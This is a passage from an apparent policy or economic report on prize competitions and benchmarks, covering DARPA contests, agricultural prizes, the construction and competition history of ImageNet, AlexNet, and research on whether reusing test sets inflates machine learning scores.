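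CSET considers prizes a proven method and recommends them for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science by applying AI to government data. The executive order that created it in November 2025 directs agencies to launch "coordinated funding opportunities or prize competitions" to draw private companies into the work, as far as the law and their budgets allow. The clause specifies no task, metric or amount, and its "or" means that an agency could comply by giving out ordinary grants.

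DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a larger contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, moved far from the original idea of a prize by awarding most of its money before the final. It offered $29.5 million for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The agency gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part, and then $2 million to each of seven semi-finalists. The remaining $8.5 million depended on the final, where Team Atlanta won $4 million. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs so that they would know the correct answers. The finalists' systems found 54 of these, more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, which is better evidence of practical value than the score. DARPA also arranged for the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so other people could use the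 losing entries as well as the winner.

### More rivals and the best result

The Congressional Research Service found little systematic evidence on whether federal prizes work. Economists have better evidence on some narrower questions, such as how many people should compete.

Adding entrants to a contest has two opposite effects. Each competitor has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less reason to work hard. But more attempts also make it more likely that somebody will find an exceptionally good solution, and a sponsor usually cares about the best entry rather than the average one. Earlier economic models concentrated on the first effect, and some concluded that the ideal number of competitors was two.

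Boudreau and colleagues tested both effects with data from TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The data covered 9,661 contests on 645 problems, about 15 per problem. Because groups of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time, the researchers could separate the effect of the number of rivals from that of the problem's difficulty. They could also see every competitor's score and skill level, not just the winner's.

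Scores fell across the whole range when there were more competitors, as the theory of effort predicts, but the top score was affected less than the rest. Whether it rose or fell depended on how uncertain the problem was, which the researchers judged by how many fields of knowledge a solution drew on. The loss of effort mattered more for problems within a single field, where programmers already had standard approaches. For problems that combined several fields, the loss of effort was smaller and more competitors improved the best result.

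A made-up example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that doubling the field from 10 entries to 20 makes everyone's score 2 points worse. On average, the best of 10 entries will be 1.54 standard deviations above its field's mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above.

| | Standard deviation | Gain from more attempts | Loss of effort | Change in best score |
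|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine problem | 3 points | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Uncertain problem | 12 points | +4 | −2 | +2 |

This supports DARPA's choice to admit many teams, since nobody knew in 2004 how to drive a robot across a desert. It would be a poor reason to invite hundreds of teams to make a small improvement to a well-understood method. The comparison is only between larger and smaller contests, so it doesn't show whether either would do better than a grant. Writing an algorithm for TopCoder is also a much smaller commitment than building a vehicle.

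### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows provide evidence on whether prizes lead to more invention. Between 1839 and 1939 the shows attracted 15,032 entries, and the society made 1,986 awards, including cash and medals. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas matched the entrants and the list of prizes offered each year with British patents. They also checked which patents the owners had paid to renew, assuming that people renew the valuable ones.

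Prizes attracted entrants, and patenting rose in the categories where the society offered them. About a fifth of the inventions at the shows had patents, and inventors were most likely to apply for patents in the year of the show, roughly a year after the society announced the prizes.

That pattern alone does not prove that prizes caused invention, because the society might have offered awards in fields where inventors were already busy. Brunt and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year schedule. It offered prizes for tillage and drainage equipment one year, cultivation and harvesting machines the next, and machines that prepared crops and animal feed in the third. This schedule was unlikely to match the natural ups and downs of invention in each field. The estimated effects of cash prizes and a gold medal were even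 larger in those years.

Medals had a larger effect than money on the number of entrants, and gold medals had the largest estimated effect. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the period studied and awarded 13, so this estimate is sensitive to what happened in a few unusual years. Cash prizes averaged about a third of the sale price of a single machine. A medal was a powerful advertisement to farmers, partly because the society tested the machines seriously. In 1877 the judges withheld the gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn because none worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it a year later with an improved version.

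Prizes can also draw inventors away from other useful work. Brunt and colleagues found no significant sign that inventors switched categories to follow the awards. Even inventors who never entered the shows patented more in the prize categories, perhaps because they learned from the awards which problems farmers considered important. The test does not rule out a change in the timing of patents. Under the rotation, a manufacturer could anticipate the year its category was due for prizes and delay a patent until then, which would raise that year's count without adding an invention.

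*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by another British society, the Royal Society of Arts, suggests the opposite. From 1750 to 1850, inventors with commercially valuable ideas mostly took out patents and ignored the prizes. The rules probably explain some of the difference, since the Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors hold a patent and win a prize. A prize that requires people to give up ownership may attract mainly those whose inventions have little commercial value. The American act of 2010 is closer to the agricultural society's rules because it lets entrants keep their intellectual property.

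### Does the sponsor pay only for success?

Supporters of prizes often argue that the sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds. The General Services Administration's *Prize competitions* says contests ensure that agencies "only pay for the best results". CSET uses the phrase "pay-for-success" and adds that failure is rare.

Sponsors often pay no prize money when contestants fail. Stine lists two NASA contests in 2008 that nobody won, one for digging up simulated lunar soil and one for extracting oxygen from it. In 1852 the agricultural society offered £1,000 for a cheap substitute for Peruvian guano, an expensive imported fertiliser, and according to Nesta, nobody won that either. With grants, the sponsors would have paid for these failed attempts. These cases also cast doubt on the claim that failure is rare, at least when the target is ambitious.

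But a sponsor has to pay for the contest whether or not anyone wins. If F is the cost of running a contest, P is the prize and q is the chance that somebody wins, the average cost per success is:

F/q + P

The 2005 race cost $7.8 million to run, plus a $2 million prize. At those figures, each success costs $9.8 million if every contest produces a winner, and $17.6 million if only half do. Most of the difference between a cheap contest and an expensive one can therefore come from F, the running cost, which prize announcements leave out.

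Contests that need only computers have administrative costs too. *Practical issues*, by Richard, Blum and colleagues, gives a budget for a four-month contest in 2020 on running an electricity network. The contest cost about €390,000, with €170,000 going to design and scientific expertise, €120,000 to engineering, €70,000 to data, and €30,000 to prizes, travel and the conference combined. They estimate that organising a contest generally takes 960 hours, or about half a working year, including 10 hours for handing out the prizes. Testing also strained the agricultural society, whose trials cost around £2,000 a year in the 1870s. The expense later became a major reason for holding fewer trials.

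The sponsor's accounts leave out what losing teams spend. DARPA described the teams' spending in 2007 as "effectively leveraging Government investment". That is right for the treasury, but any measure of the return to society has to include the teams' money and time. Losing entries can have lasting value, as Team DAD's sensor did. CSET describes a group that had never considered applying its technology to opioids before it entered a federal contest. The group went on to set up a research programme in the area, but it was one of the successful entrants. CSET recommends that agencies collect feedback from participants and publish it with the results, which could also show how much money and time the losing teams spent.

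Some of the losers' work also duplicates what other teams are doing. DARPA said all 23 vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically good enough to finish, so many teams had separately solved much the same problem of making a car steer and brake by computer. Duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, as the TopCoder results suggest, but mostly wasteful when the solutions are similar. Organisers can reduce it by supplying the routine parts. This is easy with data and much harder with cars, though DARPA did supply the emergency stop system.

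Finally, a sponsor can pay for success only if it can define success beforehand. A law on the defence budget for 2026 calls for an assessment of the benefits and costs of a possible grand challenge to make biotechnology "predictably engineerable". No one could score an entry in such a challenge until somebody chose an organism, a task and an acceptable rate of error. Some agencies avoid this problem by having judges reward proposals. In 2025, for example, the National Institutes of Health offered $1 million for ideas on how to measure researchers' contributions to shared data. The agency will have to pay before anyone knows whether the winning measure works, much as it would with a grant.

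## 2006–2017: ImageNet and the turn to deep learning

In the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, teams wrote programs to name the objects in new photographs. The organisers gave every team more than a million labelled photographs to start from, whereas DARPA's racing teams had to build their own vehicles. In 2012 a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that learn their settings from examples, won by a wide margin. Within two years nearly all the entrants were using networks with many layers, an approach known as deep learning. Many people see ImageNet as the catalyst of the AI boom that followed, according to the University of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The boom may have been due to the photographs, to the competition, or to neither if deep learning was about to succeed anyway.

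### A bet on data

Fei-Fei Li decided to build ImageNet in 2006, as a new professor at Illinois, and moved to Princeton the following January. Most computer vision researchers were trying to design better algorithms, which they tested on small collections of images. Caltech 101, a common choice, had 101 kinds of object, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 images of each. Li thought the shortage of examples was holding the field back. *In the hallways of Princeton* (Schwarz, 2025) describes her hypothesis that a computer, like a child, needs to see many examples of something, perhaps a thousand German shepherds, before it can recognise one at a glance.

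There was a statistical reason to agree with her. A flexible program can do well on a small training set by memorising accidental details, such as the grass behind most of the dogs, and then fail on new images. Researchers call this overfitting. To avoid it when they have few examples, they must keep their programs simple. A large and varied collection lets a more flexible program learn what dogs have in common. In *Where have we been?* (2017), Li and Deng describe their aim as shifting the field's attention from modelling to data.

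Colleagues were sceptical. "Prestige comes from building models," Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz, and most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. In 2009 a leading vision conference accepted ImageNet only as a poster, and the researchers handed out branded pens to attract attention, according to Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*. These recollections come mostly from people who were later proved right, so they may exaggerate the resistance.

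In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) tested existing recognition methods on 16 kinds of animal. One method did better with all the available images than with 100 per category, and another did better when people had removed images that didn't match their category. These early results supported Li's view that more and cleaner data would help, but they did not suggest that neural networks would benefit most.

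### From a dictionary to 14 million photographs

The team first considered paying students to check the images. Li and Deng estimated that this would take one person 19 years without sleep, assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images for each, three checks per image and a speed of two images a second. The team then tried using algorithms for part of the job, but worried that the resulting dataset could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. It settled on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

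The construction had five steps:

1. The researchers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller had started at Princeton in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". It has about 80,000 groups of nouns.
2. They searched for each category on several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from higher in the hierarchy ("whippet dog") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten was correct.
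3. Paid workers saw the candidates beside a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object.
4. Several workers judged each image independently. For each category, at least ten people judged an initial sample, and the team used their answers to calculate how far to trust a given set of votes. Two votes of "yes" and none of "no" gave 97 percent confidence for "cat" but only 83 percent for "Burmese cat". The system kept collecting votes until an image reached the required confidence.
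5. A separate group of people checked the images in 80 categories, which the team had picked at random from different levels of the hierarchy, and found that 99.7 percent were correct on average.

The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The team hoped to reach 50 million images within two years, but by August 2014 the full set had only 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

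### A larger version of an existing contest

Li's group started the competition in 2010 to encourage colleagues to use ImageNet as a benchmark. The group modelled it on PASCAL VOC, a yearly image recognition contest that had begun in 2005. The organisers of the two contests worked together until PASCAL VOC ended in 2012. In 2010, PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images of 20 kinds of object, while the ImageNet competition had 1,461,406 images of 1,000 kinds (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

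The competition used less than a tenth of the full dataset. From 2012 it had 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for teams to check their progress, and 100,000 for the test. The organisers collected new images for the test, so teams could not find them in the public dataset. Teams uploaded their programs' answers to a server, learned the results when the contest closed, and discussed them at a workshop. The organisers published the 2010 test answers after that round but kept later ones secret.

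Labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much, so each image had just one label. This created a problem for scoring. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would be correct but would not match the label. The organisers therefore let programs give five answers for each image:

Top-5 error = images whose label is not among the program's five answers / all test images

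Suppose a program answers "apple, lemon, strawberry, fig, orange" for this photograph. Its third answer matches, so the image does not count towards its top-5 error. If the program had answered "pomegranate" instead of "strawberry", the image would count. Under top-1 error, which considers only the first answer, the program would be wrong in both cases. The organisers also tried a measure that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

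A program that guessed at random would have an expected error of 99.5 percent, which is exactly what one unfortunate entry scored in 2014. The winners did much better:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Team led by NEC Labs America | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
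| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, from China | 3.0% |
| 2017 | Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.3% |

The figures up to 2014 are for programs trained only on the competition's own images. Some categories changed in 2011 and 2012, so small differences between the early years mean little. The test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, which makes those years easier to compare. But reusing the images caused other problems, including a Baidu team's breach of the submission limit in 2015 and doubts that led other researchers to build a replica of the test set.

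Russakovsky and colleagues also asked two people to take the test. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1 percent. Google's 2014 network had an error of 6.8 percent on the same images. The other person practised on only 100 images and got 12.0 percent wrong. Many of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar animals (the test included 120 breeds of dog) or forgetting that a category was available. The network was more likely to misclassify small or thin objects and photographs altered with filters. The winning error of 3.6 percent in 2015 therefore put machines ahead of one well-practised person on an unusual task, which is a much narrower achievement than seeing as well as people do.

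By 2017 there was little left to gain on this test. Li and Deng ended the organisers' own series that year and handed Kaggle three related contests on locating objects in photographs and video.

### Why a neural network won in 2012

The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a network later known as AlexNet. Its error was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. AlexNet got about 9,750 more of the 100,000 test images right, so luck could not explain the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9 percent confidence interval for AlexNet's error at 16.0 to 16.8 percent. DARPA's 300 test sentences of 1988 were too few to measure a difference that precisely.

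The 15.3 percent error often given for AlexNet is the score of a second version, which the team also trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the competition. AlexNet's error rate was 36 percent lower than that of the previous year's winner, or 41 percent lower for the version with extra data. The National Science Foundation's *Decoding the Visual World* overstates this reduction as half.

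The other leading entries used features that researchers had designed by hand. A program first measured properties such as the directions of edges in small patches of the image, then combined the measurements into a long list of numbers. A fairly simple classifier learned which lists went with which objects. Zachary Lipton, in Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues' *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls practitioners of the time saying that one great hand-made feature mattered far more than any difference between algorithms.

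AlexNet learned its own features from the colours of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same patterns at every position. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. During training, the program compares its answers with the labels and adjusts the filters to reduce its mistakes.

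Three things made this possible, and the competition's records give some idea of what each contributed:

- *Data.* AlexNet had 60 million adjustable settings and could easily have overfitted a small collection. However, all six teams had the same training images, so the data cannot explain why Toronto beat the others. The two previous rounds had offered about as many images without producing a similar jump. Training on the additional pictures reduced AlexNet's error by only 1.1 percentage points.
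- *Graphics processors.* These chips do many simple calculations at once, and they let the team train the network on two graphics cards in about a week. They were not enough by themselves. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam had used a graphics processor to train a classifier on hand-designed features, in the entry that won a separate contest on locating objects.
- *Network and training choices.* The team used a large, deep network and a technique called dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. The winning error then fell from 16.4 to 6.7 percent in two years on exactly the same training images, as teams found better designs.

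AlexNet's success therefore seems to have required large amounts of data, while the choice of method determined who benefited from them. Results from the competition's object detection task, in which programs had to find every object in a picture, also suggest that both data and method mattered. The task was scored by mean average precision, which TREC used for search results. When the Amsterdam team retrained its 2013 program on the larger 2014 dataset, the score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 percent. A better program raised it to 32.0 percent on the same data. But the training set had grown by only about 15 percent in images and 38 percent in marked objects, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of going from thousands of images to a million.

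### How fast researchers switched

In 2012, one of the six teams used a deep neural network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of the 24 teams did in 2013 and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014, but they do not give exact percentages. Teams could submit more than one entry, and the total number of entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016.

Established groups also switched to neural networks. In 2012 an Oxford group entered a system with hand-designed features and had an error of 27.0 percent. Two years later it entered networks with up to 19 layers, reduced its error to 7.3 percent and won the contest on locating a single object. Older methods were still competitive in 2013, when an Amsterdam group won the first detection contest with hand-designed colour features, although it used a neural network to rescore the results.

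Companies noticed too, and Google bought the AlexNet team's start-up in March 2013. Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who were on Google's winning team in 2014, had competed the year before for Berkeley and New York University respectively. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler was part of a New York University entry and also won the contest for the company Clarifai. Li took leave to become chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business and was working there by January 2017, according to Stanford University. These cases make it plausible that the competition helped companies find talent, but they do not show how many people companies would have hired without it.

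The wider field moved more slowly. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. To see how the conferences changed, they compared the main terms in NeurIPS and ICML abstracts with those at ICLR, which deep learning researchers had founded in 2013. The gap narrowed over the following decade, and the topics that had been most specific to ICLR became steadily more common at the other two.

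They also measured how closely each researcher's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2012, a researcher who scored 10 points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but the papers ranked 1.77 percentile points lower in citations. Researchers who had published the most were the least likely to change direction. The higher output gave them a reason to stay with familiar methods even as those methods attracted less attention.

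The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew afterwards. Competitors had switched within a year, so the contest appears to have changed its entrants well before it changed the rewards for other researchers. Bao and colleagues estimate that the declining popularity of some topics accounts for only about a fifth of the penalty. When they instead matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013, the difference in citations was about one percentile point and not statistically significant.

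Bao and colleagues show how large the shift to deep learning was and who took part in it. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect of persistence, and their study is even less able to isolate the effect of the competition. They date the start of the transition from AlexNet, but cheaper computing, new software and success in other fields arrived in the same years. The study also has no comparison group of researchers who had access to deep learning but had never heard of ImageNet.

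### The photographs and the ranking

Although a competition needs only a benchmark, the organisers had always intended ImageNet to supply training data too. According to ImageNet's website, the field needed both a clear central problem with an agreed measure of success and more training data. When Li shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025, the award announcement honoured datasets that "both … benchmark progress and underpin the training" of algorithms, as quoted in Princeton University's *John Hopfield and Fei-Fei Li win Queen Elizabeth Prize* (2025).

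The ImageNet photographs would have been useful to researchers even without a leaderboard. From 2009, researchers could download them and train a network without entering the contest. They also used them for pre-training, in which a network first learns general visual patterns from ImageNet and then adapts to a task with fewer examples. Most of the 2014 detection teams that used outside data pre-trained on images from the classification task.

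Still, the competition influenced which images researchers used. Its million or so images came with a standard test and a list of earlier scores. In 2017 Li and Deng noted that most researchers still pre-trained on these images, although the full set had around 15 million. Relatively few used WordNet's hierarchy, which the team had regarded as one of ImageNet's main strengths.

The competition also gave the 2012 result credibility. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton could have trained the same network on the public images and compared it with older methods themselves, but sceptics could then have suspected them of running the older methods badly. In the contest, experts in those methods prepared their own entries, the organisers withheld the test answers, and everyone had the same deadline.

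The ImageNet competition had 11 teams in 2010 and only 4 in 2011, so in 2012 it was a small event that could easily have looked like a failure. It did not need many entrants, because the few that remained included some of the best groups in the field. Many more teams entered later, and their small improvements helped reduce the error from 16.4 percent to 2.3 percent.

### Would deep learning have won anyway?

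There are good reasons to think that deep learning was already close to success and that ImageNet was only where this became visible. Neural networks had been reading handwritten numbers on cheques for years. In speech recognition, researchers at Microsoft reported in 2011 that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Graphics processors were becoming more powerful independently of any image contest. Other large image collections also appeared, including COCO, which had more than 328,000 images and 2.5 million outlined objects by 2014.

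However, the alternatives to ImageNet were not equally convincing. TinyImages, from 2008, had 80 million pictures, but each was only 32 pixels wide, and Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25 percent were correct. The Lotus Hill dataset was available only to buyers. COCO came two years after AlexNet, and its creators already knew what a large dataset could do, so it is poor evidence of what would have existed without ImageNet. Scored competitions also contributed to the speech result, because the test recordings came from a NIST evaluation, part of the tradition that DARPA had started in the 1980s.

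Those who credit the competition answer that the main obstacle was disbelief in deep learning. According to Bao and colleagues, most machine learning researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Russakovsky, who helped to run the 2012 round, told Schwarz that it was "the moment when people started to believe that deep learning models actually worked". The entries support her account. Five of the six teams in 2012 still used older methods, although Microsoft's speech result had been public for a year. A year after AlexNet, most teams had switched to deep networks.

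Li and Krishna make a broader version of this argument in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), attributing much of the progress in object recognition to the pursuit of shared, critical problems. Li and Russakovsky are well placed to know what their colleagues thought, but they have an obvious stake in the conclusion. Another explanation for the speed of the switch is that AlexNet's lead was so large that almost any competent test would have revealed it, and researchers could confirm the advantage by training a similar network themselves. A trusted ranking is most necessary when the difference between methods is small or the test is easy to manipulate.

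The competition therefore most likely brought the change in computer vision forward, perhaps by a year or two, since speech researchers were already moving to deep learning and suitable hardware was on sale. This is a judgement from the sequence of events, and nobody has measured how much later the change would have come without the competition. The dataset probably deserves more credit than the ranking, because it took years of work that few others were willing to do. Deep learning is now so widely used that even a short acceleration could have been worth a great deal, but it would be wrong to credit ImageNet with all of the technology's value.

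### Who paid for ImageNet

The public contribution is hard to trace. Li has said the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. Yet NSF describes her as the holder of one of its early-career awards in its account of ImageNet's 2009 launch. Her curriculum vitae dates that award to July 2009, the month after the team presented the first 3.2 million images. The award could have supported the dataset's later growth and the competition, but it can hardly have paid for the original version.

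The 2009 paper acknowledges one federal grant, which funded Kai Li, a senior Princeton computer scientist (no relation to Fei-Fei Li) who had backed the project. NSF (2005) lists the grant as $900,001 from July 2005 to June 2009 for storage systems that could search images, sound and genetic data by similarity. The grant began before Fei-Fei Li decided to build ImageNet, and its description does not mention the project. *Princeton CASS* (2006) lists the same grant among several that supported Kai Li's wider work on search. Only part of the $900,001 can have gone to ImageNet, and the amount is unknown.

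Companies and universities also contributed. Kai Li had research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, and Fei-Fei Li from Microsoft and Google. Fellowships supported two of the students. The acknowledgements on ImageNet's website list Google, the chip company Nvidia, NSF, Amazon's search subsidiary A9, Princeton and Stanford, without giving amounts. For the competition, Russakovsky and colleagues thank Stanford, the University of North Carolina, Google and Facebook as sponsors, and Nvidia for providing computing power to the 2014 entrants. They list no government agency as a sponsor, although public money may have paid some of the organisers' salaries.

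The labelling itself was probably fairly cheap. At the speed the team had assumed for its students, three checks on 10,000 candidates in each of 21,841 categories would take about 91,000 hours. If workers earned $5 an hour, which is a guess, the labelling would cost about $455,000. Slower work would cost more, and this rough estimate leaves out the researchers' time, the servers and everything the competing teams spent.

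There is no published total for the cost of the dataset or the competition, and no record of how much taxpayers paid. NSF says it has invested more than $1 billion since the late 1960s in research that helps computers interpret visual information, but that figure covers work by many groups. Without a cost, a public share or an estimate of how long deep learning would otherwise have taken to develop, nobody can calculate a benefit-cost ratio for ImageNet like the one for TREC.

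## 2015–2026: Whether test sets survive repeated use

Researchers kept using ImageNet as a benchmark after the competition ended, and they often chose their next design based on how the last one had scored. Textbooks advise against such adaptive reuse because it can inflate scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". If reuse had inflated ImageNet scores, part of the fall in the error rate would have been an illusion, and money spent on shared tests would have bought less progress than the scores suggest.

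### How chance errors build up

Suppose a test set has n examples and teams submit k methods, all of which they chose before anyone saw a score. Each score will differ a little from the method's true error rate by chance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit on the probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε:

Probability ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the probability to 5 percent and solving for ε gives the margin within which all the scores should lie, with 95 percent confidence:

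ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one method and 2.5 points for 10,000 methods. The margin is roughly proportional to the square root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of methods and n is the number of examples. A test set can therefore reliably score a huge number of methods if nobody uses the results to design later ones.

Adaptive reuse breaks this calculation, because later methods depend on the test set through the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show how badly it can go wrong with an attack on a test that has yes-or-no answers:

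1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score 50 percent or better.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets give.

By luck, the remaining sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 sets of guesses and 10,000 examples, each remaining set is right about 50.4 percent of the time on average, but the vote scores about 71 percent. On new examples it would score 50 percent. The worst-case error grows as the square root of the ratio of sets of guesses to examples. When the two numbers are equal, this comes to 1, the whole range of possible scores, so the accuracy of the test score is not guaranteed.

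No honest team works this way, but a team that keeps every small change that happens to raise its score does something similar on a smaller scale.

### Publishing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt's solution is to tell competitors less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, treats each team as follows:

1. The organiser sets a margin, such as 0.5 percentage points.
2. The team submits a method, and the organiser calculates its error on the test set.
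3. If the error is lower than the team's best published figure by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest half point.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure.

If a team's published error is 20.0 percent and its next method has an error of 19.7 percent, the leaderboard still shows 20.0, and the team cannot tell whether the method was slightly better or much worse. An error of 19.3 percent would change the figure to 19.5. Random guessing now reveals very little, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. The figure can change only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, which limits the number of sequences of published figures a team could see. Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary formula to every method that could appear in any of those sequences.

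The resulting guarantee is weak, but additional submissions loosen it only slightly. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, it limits the error to about 17 points at 95 percent confidence. A million submissions would raise that limit only to about 19 points. The error can be much smaller in practice. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range that chance would produce for methods chosen in advance, while an ordinary leaderboard showed badly inflated scores.

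However, the Ladder also hides small improvements that are real. To see how much this matters, Blum and Hardt tested 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and most of the score differences there were too small to be reliable. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first.

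### New tests for old methods

The most direct way to check whether researchers have overfitted a test set is to build another one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection process, using the same photo website, photographs from a similar period and paid workers given the original instructions. They tested dozens of published models on 10,000 new images and compared the results with scores on ImageNet's validation images, whose correct labels were public and which most researchers had used to develop their methods.

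Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent on its first answer, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets, and the model that ranked first on the original set came third on the new one, nearly tied with the new leader.

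Recht and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the drop. Chance cannot explain it, because 10,000 images give a margin of about one point. Models could have become adapted to the old images, or the new images could simply be harder. To separate these two, they looked at how the drop varied between models:

New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60 percent on the old images would score about 46 percent on the new ones, and a model that scored 80 percent would score about 69, so the 20-point gap would widen to about 22. The later, better models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by selecting only the easiest new images. Results were similar for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures,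 where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the best models again lost the least.

This is good evidence against a gradual build-up of overfitting, although it would miss any overfitting that affected every model equally. It also does not show that the labels were right. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected ones. The two scores rose together among the weaker models but were less closely related among the best. Several models already matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. For models that accurate, a higher score on the original labels could mean that a model had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

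Kaggle provides a larger natural experiment because its contests, like the Fragile Families Challenge, score each entry on both a visible and a sealed part of the test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found them very close in most contests. The largest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 examples in the visible part. For methods chosen in advance, the formula gives a margin of about half a percentage point, and the real entries behaved much as if they had been chosen that way.

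Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with large gaps. One had not split its data at random. Three had fewer than 250 examples in one part of the test. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Signs of overfitting were stronger among the top tenth of entries, but in the largest contests they amounted to at most about one percentage point.

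Kaggle's rules may have contributed to this good result. The site limits how often a team can submit, and competitors know that the sealed part will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to pursue lucky gains on the visible part. The study therefore shows that contests with these safeguards work well, but it is weaker evidence about a benchmark whose answers are public and whose users publish whatever scores best.

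Rankings can even survive a change to completely different images. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size as the competition's, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but made it as different as they could. They chose categories that ImageNet did not have, took images from a huge web collection, and had a program label them by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, from AlexNet to models of the 2020s, allowing each the same amount of tuning. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracies ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet.

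Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that, for ranking models, there may be nothing special about ImageNet except its size and diversity, so another large collection might have guided researchers to the same designs. The experiment does not show that the competition was unnecessary, because the web collection did not exist when Li's team was working and researchers had already invented all nine designs by the time of the experiment. The nine are also landmarks with large differences between them, whereas a small improvement on one dataset could easily vanish on the other.

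### Why practice was kinder than theory

Blum and Hardt suggest that careful researchers imitate the Ladder without meaning to. If they change course only when a new method clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the chance variation that an attacker would exploit.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several other explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. On a test with many categories, a wrong guess reveals little about the right answer, which slows an attack. Researchers may also respond mainly to recent results, and so use less of the full record than the worst case assumes.

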